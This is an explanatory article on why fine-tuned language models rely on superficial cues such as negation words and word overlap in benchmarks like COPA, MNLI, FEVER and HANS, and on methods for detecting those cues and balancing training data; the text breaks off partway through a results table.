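# Training language models to be right for the right reasons instead of relying on superficial cues

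## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

A language model is right for the wrong reasons when it answers correctly by relying on a feature of the text that happens to accompany correct answers, instead of the reasoning the question was meant to test. One item in the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), an English test of causal reasoning, states "The stain came out of the shirt" and asks whether the cause was "I bleached the shirt" or "I patched the shirt". A person picks the first because bleach removes stains. But the two choices differ in only one word. If "bleached" had appeared mostly in correct choices during training, and "patched" mostly in wrong ones, a model could pick correctly even with the sentence about the stain deleted.

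That pair of words is only an illustration, and the words that hint at the answer in COPA are more common ones. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, counted words in the 500 training items. In 106 items, "a" appears in only one of the two choices, and that choice is correct 57.5% of the time. For "was", the figure is 61.8% of 55 items. When only one choice contains "the", that choice is wrong about 61% of the time. Each of these hints is weak, but a model can combine them. When the researchers gave RoBERTa, a widely used language model of the time, only the two choices, it got 59.6% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

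Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture and face changed involuntarily as the taps neared the right number.

A *superficial cue* is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but that the model is not meant to use for the task. Researchers also call it a shortcut, an artifact, a bias or a spurious feature. The *intended reasoning* is the way the task's designers meant the model to get the answer from the input.

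### The tasks

Much of the research on cues uses COPA and three other tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, has about 393,000 training pairs. Crowd workers typically write part of such data, and their writing habits create patterns in it. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He et al., 2022), a survey, reports that NLI models tend to answer "contradiction" when a word like "never" or "no" appears. Entailed hypotheses also tend to be shorter than neutral ones, which suggests that workers often made them by deleting words from the premise.

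In the Commonsense Explanation task, a model is given a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and must choose which of three candidate reasons explains why it makes no sense. The correct one here is "Apple can not be drunk". In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on the candidate reasons without the statement. It scored 82.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The strongest cue was the word "not", which in the apple example appears as a separate word only in the correct reason.

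FEVER is a fact-verification task. The model takes a claim and a piece of evidence and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient to judge it. The training set has about 243,000 items.

### Fine-tuning and what the loss measures

For each of these tasks, researchers usually start from a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and continue its training on labelled examples of the task. This is fine-tuning. In COPA the model produces a score for each choice, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the higher score wins. Training converts the scores into probabilities,

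$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1}+e^{y_2}},$$

and minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ of the correct choice, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent then changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers this loss.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives "I bleached the shirt" a probability of 0.9 because bleach removes stains has the same loss as one that gives it 0.9 because of a familiar word.

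### Easy and hard instances

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a model relies on cues, so researchers divide the test items. They train a *cue-only model*, which sees only part of the input and can succeed only through cues. Items that it solves are *easy instances*, and the rest are *hard instances*. For COPA, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues trained the choices-only RoBERTa three times from different random seeds and called an item easy if all three runs got it right, which gave 190 easy and 310 hard items. The split is noisy, because three runs of random guessing would all get the same 62 or so of the 500 items right by chance.

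BERT-large, an older model than RoBERTa, scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones after fine-tuning on complete COPA items. Cues probably explain only part of this 12-point gap. An earlier method, which compares how often words of the premise and the choices occur together in a large corpus, scored 75.3% and 69.0%. It never trains on COPA, so it cannot have learned COPA's cues, and the easy items are probably a little easier in themselves. RoBERTa-large has the same 6.3-point gap as this method, about half of BERT-large's, so the evidence that it relies on cues in COPA is weak.

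The difference is much larger on Commonsense Explanation. In experiments by Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, the smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the full input, scored 95.0% on easy instances and 62.1% on hard ones. Its overall score was still 87.7%, because 1,572 of the 2,021 test instances are easy.

A model that relies on superficial cues can fail when it is put to use. A test set from the same collection as the training set contains the same cues, so the model's accuracy on it (*in-distribution accuracy*) stays high and doesn't reveal the problem. Accuracy falls when the text comes from a different source and the cue is missing or misleading. For instance, a fact-checking model that relies on negation words would tend to reject true claims that contain "not". Du, He and colleagues cite a drop of more than 20% in the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, when the test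 data no longer share the training data's distribution.

### Why training takes up cues first

Suppose a cue points to the correct one of two choices 90% of the time. Before training, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.693 (in natural logarithms). A model that always gives the cued choice a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325. Following the cue therefore removes more than half of the loss without using the premise.

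Following a superficial cue also weakens the training signal for the intended reasoning. Each example changes the model's scores in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. That probability averages 0.5 at the start and 0.18 once the model follows the cue, so the signal drops by nearly two thirds. If the cue never fails, the signal shrinks towards zero. A weak cue such as "a" in COPA has little effect, since following it lowers the loss on the items where it applies only from 0.693 to 0.682.

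Frequency is a large part of what makes a cue worth taking up. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked the words of a training set by their local mutual information with each label,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(w,y)$ reflects how often word $w$ occurs with label $y$, and the logarithm measures how far the word shifts the odds of that label. A rare word can be very informative and still score low. At the top of the ranking stand function words, negations, punctuation and numbers, while the words that carry the meaning of a sentence sit far down a long tail.

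The same researchers then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction, to see which words BERT relied on. At least one of the three most influential words was in the top 5% of the ranking for 66.0% of MNLI examples and 31.4% of FEVER examples. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the top-ranked words also make up much of any English sentence. Individual cases are more persuasive, such as one where the premise is about raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis is that national savings are 18 now. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment, and the researchers traced the error to the number 18.

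Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also observed that models learn the frequent cues during the steep drop in loss at the start of training, and the rarer ones only gradually after that. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) isolates this delay in a toy experiment. The label depends entirely on one part of the input, while a second part, the cue, agrees with the label only a fixed share of the time. A linear model can represent a perfect solution, but the networks tended to stay for many training steps at exactly the accuracy that the cue alone provides.

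*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this head start in a simplified mathematical model of a neural network. Early in training the network learns the cue faster than the intended feature if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and of the intended feature in the input, and $\alpha$ is how regularly the cue accompanies the label. For the model to learn the cue faster early in training, the cue needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature at $\alpha = 0.95$, but more than twice as strong at $\alpha = 0.75$. So the model may learn the cue faster at first even if the cue predicts the label less well than the intended feature does.

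Strength in this sense is close to what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the answer. In its experiments, which included image classifiers, models relied on easily extracted features more than those features' predictive value justified, and deeper networks did so more. The word "not" in a sentence is about as easy to extract as a feature can be, whereas judging whether bleach removes stains requires knowledge from outside the text.

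*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the data, where the total length is the bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed to record what the rule fails to predict. On this account, a model moves from a simple cue to a complex feature only when the better predictions save more bits than the longer rule adds. The 90% cue above leaves about 0.47 bits per example unexplained, so if an intended rule that predicts perfectly takes 1,000 more bits to state, switching to it shortens the total description after roughly 2,100 examples. If the cue never fails, switching saves nothing, and more of the same data won't make the model switch.

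A language model can come to rely on superficial cues without a built-in bias toward simplicity. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in training, but notes that they may actually favor patterns that are disproportionately common, which in natural data tend to be simple. The distinction matters for preventing reliance on cues because, if frequency drives the preference, making the cue rarer or the intended pattern more common should help even when the cue stays just as easy to extract.

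*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models fine-tuned with a reward instead of labelled examples.

### Cues in the fine-tuning of large models

Most of the experiments above used models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Much larger models start fine-tuning with far more knowledge of language, so they might avoid the problem. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 24 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. They planted an irrelevant token, such as a date, in training texts of one class only, then compared each model's behaviour on test texts with and without such tokens.

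In the most extreme setting, every training text in one class contained a single date. When every test text also contained a date, the fine-tuned model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 texts to that class, regardless of their content. The unmodified model had split them 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes.

Here the cue predicted the label perfectly, so once a model had learned it, the loss provided no signal to learn anything else. When the tokens appeared in only half of the texts of one class, but made up as much as a tenth of each text's length, the results varied widely. On film reviews, with the smallest LoRA setting, accuracy was 20.14 points higher with the cue than without it for a model of 22 million parameters and 0.95 points higher for Llama-3-8B. The gap did not shrink steadily with model size, since it was 12.3 points for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

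LoRA is at most part of the cause. In a later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) found gaps of 1.46 to 14.79 points on the same reviews after fine-tuning all the weights. He suggests, without claiming to prove it, that a planted token shifts the model's internal representation in one consistent direction, whereas the meaning of a review is spread over many. Where relying on that one direction is enough to lower the loss, adjusting the others does little to lower it further.

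The cues in these experiments are artificial. The researchers found few or no single words that predict the label as reliably in the four original datasets, so we cannot infer from these results how often real fine-tuning data contain such a cue. But the results give us reason to doubt that a large model would ignore one.

### A defect of the data or a failure to learn

One response is to blame the dataset and remove the regularity from it, either by deleting the items that carry it or by adding mirrored instances in which the formerly wrong choice is right. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues instead see reliance on cues "not as a defect of datasets, but as a failure to learn". On this view, the data can stay as they are and the training needs to change, whether in the loss, the internal representation or the procedure by which the model updates its parameters.

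The dataset view is logically sound in one important case, when the cue and the intended reasoning give the same answer on every training example. Those examples alone cannot show which of the two the designers wanted. That information has to come from outside the training set, either from new examples or from a statement of what the cue is.

But Du, He and colleagues point out that cleaning a dataset removes only the cues that somebody has recognised, so a refined dataset may still contain regularities that people find hard to spot. Not every cue is clearly a defect, either. Negation does bear on whether two sentences contradict each other, and a model that ignored "not" altogether would misread many sentences. Easy instances are legitimate questions too, so Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues ask for a model that does well on both easy and hard instances, and they count a gain on the hard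 ones at the expense of the easy ones as only a partial success.

The two views are less opposed in practice than they sound. As a remedy, these researchers propose a form of meta-learning in which errors on a second set of examples correct the way the model learns from the first. The second set must still include examples on which the cue does not work, and someone has to write or find them.

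## Finding the cues and building a test that exposes them

Researchers have to identify a cue before they can write or find examples on which it doesn't work. They usually start by training a cue-only model to see whether the data contain cues, and then locate those cues. Next, they build a test on which the cues don't help. Finally, they remove a suspected cue from individual inputs to see whether the predictions of the model being tested change.

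### Training a cue-only model

Given only the candidate reasons in Commonsense Explanation, the smaller RoBERTa scored 82.1%, and Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues got 85.4% from RoBERTa-large. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence, and it scored 61.7%. The leading system in the FEVER competition, which reads the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher than BERT. Guessing would score 33.3% on either dataset.

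Factual knowledge, as well as cues, can raise a model's score above chance. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia may have learned that Aristotle spent time in Athens. To estimate this effect, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so pretraining accounts for about 3 of the 24 points above chance. It probably accounts for a larger share of BERT's score above chance, because BERT learned from far more than single words.

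A high cue-only score doesn't prove that a model given the full input uses the same cues. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tried to establish whether models do so on a task where they read a claim and a reason, then pick the assumption (the *warrant*) that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

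BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task. With only the two warrants as input, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised that score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to reach 77%, and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's performance. This is weak evidence because it uses the best of 20 runs. The median run scored 67.5% with the warrants alone, but only 57.4% when the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added. Their better evidence is a mirrored test set, described below.

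Hiding part of the input also hides any cue in how the parts relate, such as how many words a premise and a hypothesis share. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) looked for such cues in COPA by keeping the premise intact and shuffling the words within each answer choice. RoBERTa still got 78% right. But a shuffled sentence about catching the flu still contains "catch" and "flu", and a person could often guess from those words why a host cancelled a party. Some of RoBERTa's correct answers therefore probably came from ordinary knowledge of which events are related, rather than from superficial cues.

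### Locating the cue

Once a cue-only model beats chance, the next job is to find out which words it could be using. For tasks with two choices, Niven and Kao define three quantities. Let $T^{(i)}_j$ be the set of words in choice $j$ of item $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct choice, and let $n$ be the number of items. The *applicability* of a word $k$ is the number of items in which it appears in one choice but not in the other:

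$$\alpha_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\exists j:\; k\in T^{(i)}_j \,\wedge\, k\notin T^{(i)}_{\neg j}\right].$$

*Productivity* is the share of those items in which the choice containing the word is correct,

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\exists j:\; k\in T^{(i)}_j \,\wedge\, k\notin T^{(i)}_{\neg j}\,\wedge\, y_i=j\right],$$

and *coverage* is the share of all items to which the word applies, $\xi_k=\alpha_k/n$.

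Take 500 two-choice questions in which some word stands in only one of the choices in 100 questions, and that choice is correct in 70 of them. Productivity is 0.70 and coverage is 0.20. Someone who picks the choice with the word whenever it applies, and guesses otherwise, gets 70 questions right from the word and about 200 of the other 400 by luck, which is 54%. In general this guesser's accuracy is

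$$\tfrac12+\xi_k\left(\pi_k-\tfrac12\right),$$

so a cue needs both high productivity and high coverage to be worth much.

The strongest single-word cue in the warrant task is "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. By the formula above, using this cue alone would give 57% accuracy. On the test set, its productivity is only 0.52, which would give less than 52%. The warrants-only BERT did far better, so it must have combined many cues. Niven and Kao also found cues in very common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not".

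Small datasets also produce cues by chance. The 57.5% for "a" in COPA is 61 of 106 items, where an even split would give 53. That excess is about 1.5 standard deviations, and in a list of several hundred words, many will show one that large by chance. A model can still learn a chance cue from the training items, but it won't help on new ones, so a cue that matters for test scores has to appear in a second sample too.

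Productivity compares competing choices within one item, but each FEVER input gets one of three fixed labels. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked pairs of adjacent words by local mutual information, introduced earlier for single words. For a given pair and label, this measure takes the share of all word-pair occurrences that are this pair under this label, and multiplies it by the logarithm of the factor by which the pair raises the label's probability.

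Suppose the word in the 500 questions appears in no other choice, and each of the 1,000 choices is counted once. The word's score for the label "correct" is $0.07\times\ln(0.70/0.50)\approx 0.024$. A word that appears in just ten choices, all of them correct, scores only $0.01\times\ln 2\approx 0.007$. The guesser's accuracy ranks the two words the same way, since it is only 51% with the rare word.

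"Did not" tops FEVER's list for refuted claims, with 83% of its occurrences in the training data falling in such claims. "Yet to" ranks second despite a higher share, 90%, because it is rarer. "Refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" are also in the top ten. The annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them. The pattern is at least as strong in the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, so relying on it doesn't lower a model's score there.

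Counting finds only the cues someone chooses to count, so neither measure would reveal that the longer choice tends to be correct, or that entailed hypotheses repeat words from the premise.

### Splitting the test set into easy and hard

The test that takes the least work is the split into easy and hard instances, which needs no new examples. Its weakness is that "hard" only means hard for the cue-only model used to make the split, so a stronger method may still find cues in the hard instances. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. Other researchers had found that language models could often do this from the choices alone, and released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompting a model with only the choices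 works less well. Chandak and colleagues showed that GoldenSwag still contains plenty of cues by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the choices alone. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, more than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag.

Hard subsets may also collect mislabelled items. If an item's label is wrong, the cues are likely to point to a different choice, so the helper model's answer is marked wrong and the item goes into the hard subset. Suppose 2% of the 2,021 test items in Commonsense Explanation had wrong labels and all of them landed in the hard subset. They would make up 9% of its 449 items, and a model with perfect understanding would score about 91%. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the hard items by hand before drawing conclusions from a low score.

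### Writing tests on which the cue fails

A *challenge set* avoids the dependence on a helper model, because its authors know which cue it neutralises and how.

In the warrant task, the wrong warrant was written so that, together with the reason, it supports the opposite of the claim. This let Niven and Kao make a second version of each item by negating the claim and swapping the labels. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the reason is still that people can choose not to use it, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. With both versions in the test set, every word in the warrants appears equally often in correct and wrong choices. The accuracy of BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its average fell to 50%. This drop is much stronger evidence that BERT relied on cues than the warrants-only score, because the new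 items use the same warrants and require the same kind of reasoning.

FEVER offers no such shortcut, so Schuster and colleagues wrote new sentences by hand for their *symmetric test set*:

1. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, with the label "supports" or "refutes".
2. They wrote a new claim and new evidence that stand in the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact.
3. They made sure that each new sentence stands in the opposite relation to its original counterpart, so that crossing old and new gives two more pairs with the opposite label.

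One original claim denies that the basketball player Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, and the result is four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons (original) | Refutes |
| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played only for the Giants (new) | Refutes |
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | He played only for the Giants (new) | Supports |
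| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons (original) | Supports |

"Did not" now appears once with each label, and so does every other phrase in the claims and evidence. A model that reads only the claim scores exactly 50% on the complete set. The set leaves out FEVER's third label, which marks claims with insufficient evidence.

The researchers did this for 239 original pairs, which gave 956 pairs in total. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. The leading FEVER system scored 81.8% on FEVER's own "supports" and "refutes" items but 58.7% on the newly written pairs, and BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. The comparison leaves out the original pairs because the researchers had picked them from items that the leading system got right.

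This drop may not come from phrases like "did not" alone. Evidence that Johnson played only for the Giants contradicts what a model may have learned about him in training, so a model that answered from memory would also fail. Answering from memory is also a fault in fact-checking, where the task is to judge the claim by the evidence, but it needs a different remedy than reliance on negation cues does. Schuster and colleagues also used the set to test a reweighted training loss, which is one of the methods for discounting examples.

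HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), introduced by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, is the standard test for cues in the relationship between the premise and the hypothesis. They guessed that an NLI model trained on MNLI might learn the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. They defined two narrower versions of this rule and counted how often MNLI's training examples agree with each.

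| Assumption: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | MNLI examples for | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

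Even the 261 counterexamples provide little training signal against the assumption. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label these correctly by using that mismatch as a second cue for contradiction.

HANS has 30,000 items generated from sentence templates, 10,000 for each assumption. Each assumption gives the right answer for half of its items and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

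A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test data. On HANS, BERT and three older models were nearly always right on examples where the assumption holds. On examples where the assumption fails, they mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

Scores this far below chance are more informative than the 50% on the mirrored warrants, because a model that had learned nothing about arguments would also score 50% there. A model that is almost always right on one half of HANS and almost always wrong on the other must be following something the two halves share. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right overall, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

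BERT probably has the grammatical knowledge it needs for these sentences. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects. They conclude that MNLI did too little to make the model apply that knowledge. But HANS tests only for cues that McCoy and colleagues thought of, so a model could pass it while relying on another cue, such as the length of the hypothesis.

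A simpler option for multiple-choice questions is to remove the choices. Chandak and colleagues have the model answer freely and use a second model to check whether the answer matches the reference. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how well different grading methods agreed with a rule-based check of the free answers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Matching with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while ordinary multiple-choice scoring scored 0.26. Removing the choices works only if the question has one answer that a model could be expected to produce. A COPA item, which asks for the more plausible of two causes, has no such answer without its choices.

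### Removing the cue from individual inputs

A challenge set shows that a model fails when a cue misleads it. To test whether the model's predictions depend on a particular cue, researchers can remove the cue from an input without changing the correct label and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both this test and the search for cues.

Their method first has GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input, so that the pattern's occurrences can be counted. For example, a line might check whether the premise and the hypothesis share more than two words. On a sample of 5,000 MNLI examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the method repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.

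A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that predict a label, correcting for the number of patterns tested, and retests them on held-out data. This filters out accidental cues that a simple word count would pick up. The last step groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones.

For each of the ten patterns, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern, changing as little as possible. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds. Ravuru and Srivastava say the classifier relies on a pattern if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

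By this standard, BERT-base relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base on six, with the same result in three training runs each. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. The three patterns that affected only BERT all involve negations or words like "always" and "never". One model's reliance on a cue is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both are trained on the same data.

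The remaining pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest statistical link to its label of all ten. It failed the test, but 27 edited examples were too few to settle whether the models use it, and the average drop of 7.4 points was about the same as for some patterns that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence for that general point.

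The drops may also overstate how much the models rely on cues. A person checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that five had changed slightly in meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the right answer, even a model that used no cues would lower its probability for the original answer by up to 10 points on average. Changes in meaning can't explain all of the drops, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edits as BERT and some of them barely affected its predictions. Patterns that occur together are also removed together, so each drop is at best an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern.

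*UNMASK* includes film reviews as a control, since words like "terrible" and "excellent" predict the label very well but are also what the task is about. The filter selected ten such patterns in each of two review datasets, and 13 of the 20 had enough examples to test. By the method's standard, BERT relied on none of them, because removing a word while preserving the sentiment changed its predictions by less than one point on average. On online comments labelled for toxicity, however, both models responded strongly to all ten patterns. Six of these were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, and removing such words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points.

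A full run on MNLI costs $9.54 in language model fees, mostly for the edits. The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and most aspects of style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing stage, on preference data for reward models, where apologetic refusals were among the strongest patterns. They have not tested the editing stage on large language models.

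### Prompted models and current ones

Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples gives a model many opportunities to learn a dataset's cues, so a model that sees only a few examples might avoid them. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label, using prompts that turn each task into filling in a blank. Because the model is still fine-tuned, this differs from prompting a present-day chat model.

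On HANS, the prompted model trained on 48 MNLI examples scored 98.7% where word overlap gives the right answer and 7.4% where it doesn't, or about 53% overall. The standard RoBERTa-base in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, a smaller model trained on the full MNLI data, scored 74.5%. Forty-eight examples seem too few to have taught the prompted model to rely so heavily on word overlap. It probably already tended to treat similar sentences as agreeing, and needed more counterexamples than it got. Shuffling the words of both sentences hardly changed its answers, which also suggests that it made little use of word order.

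On COPA, the model did about equally well on the original easy and hard instances with up to 32 training examples (77.7% and 76.8% with 32), but the gap grew to almost 5 points with 100. On the split made by shuffling the answer choices, the gap was 27 points with only eight examples, although that split may partly separate items that are difficult for other reasons.

On MNLI, the model scored 69.5% on items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa could solve and 38.6% on the rest. This split is doubtful because the hypothesis-only model reportedly solved 90.1% of the items. That is more than McCoy and colleagues' BERT solved using both the premise and the hypothesis, and far above the 53.9% that a simpler hypothesis-only classifier reached in 2018. The HANS results don't depend on this split.

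*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) applied the partial-input test to 12 large language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. All the models did well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when they saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the choices.

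The models' written reasoning suggests that cues explain only part of this. In 180 examples from three models, some choices rested on superficial features, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out what the question had been. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then picked the right answer and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. Superficial strategies were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

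Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the models may have seen some of these questions in training, so Balepur and colleagues treat the evidence as soft. Still, the result undermines the partial-input test's assumption that a cue-only model can succeed only by using cues, because a model that can reconstruct the question from the choices has another way to succeed.

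Fine-tuning a small model on the answer choices alone is a better way to check a dataset for cues than prompting. Chandak and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge with ten choices per question. Without seeing the questions, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 10% for guessing. On MMLU, the older version with four choices, the fine-tuned model scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong choices in MMLU-Pro, and machine-written choices appear to be easier to tell apart from the correct one. This test doesn't measure how much a large model uses those cues when it can also see the question. Measuring that requires a challenge set or edited inputs.

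### What to fix before training

Evaluating any method for reducing reliance on cues requires two accuracies, one on easy instances and one on hard instances or a challenge set, because a single overall figure can hide a change in either. Commonsense Explanation has 3.5 easy instances for every hard one, so a method that gains 3 points of accuracy on the hard instances but loses 1 point on the easy ones lowers overall accuracy.

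How much easy accuracy one should give up depends on where the model will be used. Let $h$ be the share of inputs in use on which cues don't help. A method that gains $g$ points on hard instances and loses $l$ on easy ones makes fewer errors in total if

$$l<\frac{h}{1-h}\,g.$$

If the inputs resemble the Commonsense Explanation test set, $h$ is 0.22, and a gain of 10 points on hard instances justifies a loss of at most 2.9 on easy ones. If cues are useless for half of the inputs, the same gain justifies a loss of up to 10. A larger loss may be acceptable when errors on cue-free inputs do more harm, for example when a fact-checker rejects true claims because they contain "not".

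Researchers should choose this limit, the helper model that defines the split, and the data for tuning the method before they see any results. Tuning on the challenge set would make it a kind of training data. They should also check that the test is large enough for the limit. COPA has 190 easy instances, so a limit of one point would amount to about two questions.

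## Balancing the data so that cues carry no information

When a word appears mostly in correct answers, one remedy is to add training examples in which it appears in wrong answers, until it no longer predicts the label. People or language models can write these examples. When a model cannot be retrained, a related technique is to edit its inputs. Researchers disagree about how much to balance a dataset, because removing every regularity would leave a model nothing to learn.

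### Mirrored instances

The mirrored instance of the COPA item about the stained shirt keeps both choices but changes the premise to "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", so the correct cause is now "I patched the shirt".

In the earlier example of 500 questions, a word stood in only one of the choices in 100 questions, and that choice was correct in 70 of them, a productivity of 0.70. Mirroring every question adds another 100 with the word, and the choice containing it is correct in only 30 of them. Productivity over both sets is

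$$\frac{70+30}{100+100}=0.50.$$

The result is 0.50 whatever the starting value, because every choice is now correct once and wrong once. The same holds for word pairs, length and any other property of the choices, including ones nobody has noticed. But mirroring doesn't balance cues that depend on both the premise and the choice, such as when the correct choice tends to repeat words from the premise.

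*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* introduces *Balanced COPA*, which contains the 500 original training items and a mirrored version of each. Five fluent English speakers wrote the new premises. They were told to stay close to the wording and length of the original premise and to avoid repeating words from the choices.

The majority vote of crowd workers was right on 97 of 100 mirrored items and on all 100 of the originals they saw. Workers agreed with each other less often on the mirrored items, because some of those items depend on a small detail. In one, changing "I received a package in the mail" to "I received someone's package in the mail" makes a trip to the post office a more likely result than curiosity.

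The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on either the original or the balanced items and tested both models on the original COPA test set. They also fine-tuned them on a balanced set of 500 items, to match the size of the original training set. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
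| BERT | 500 original | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
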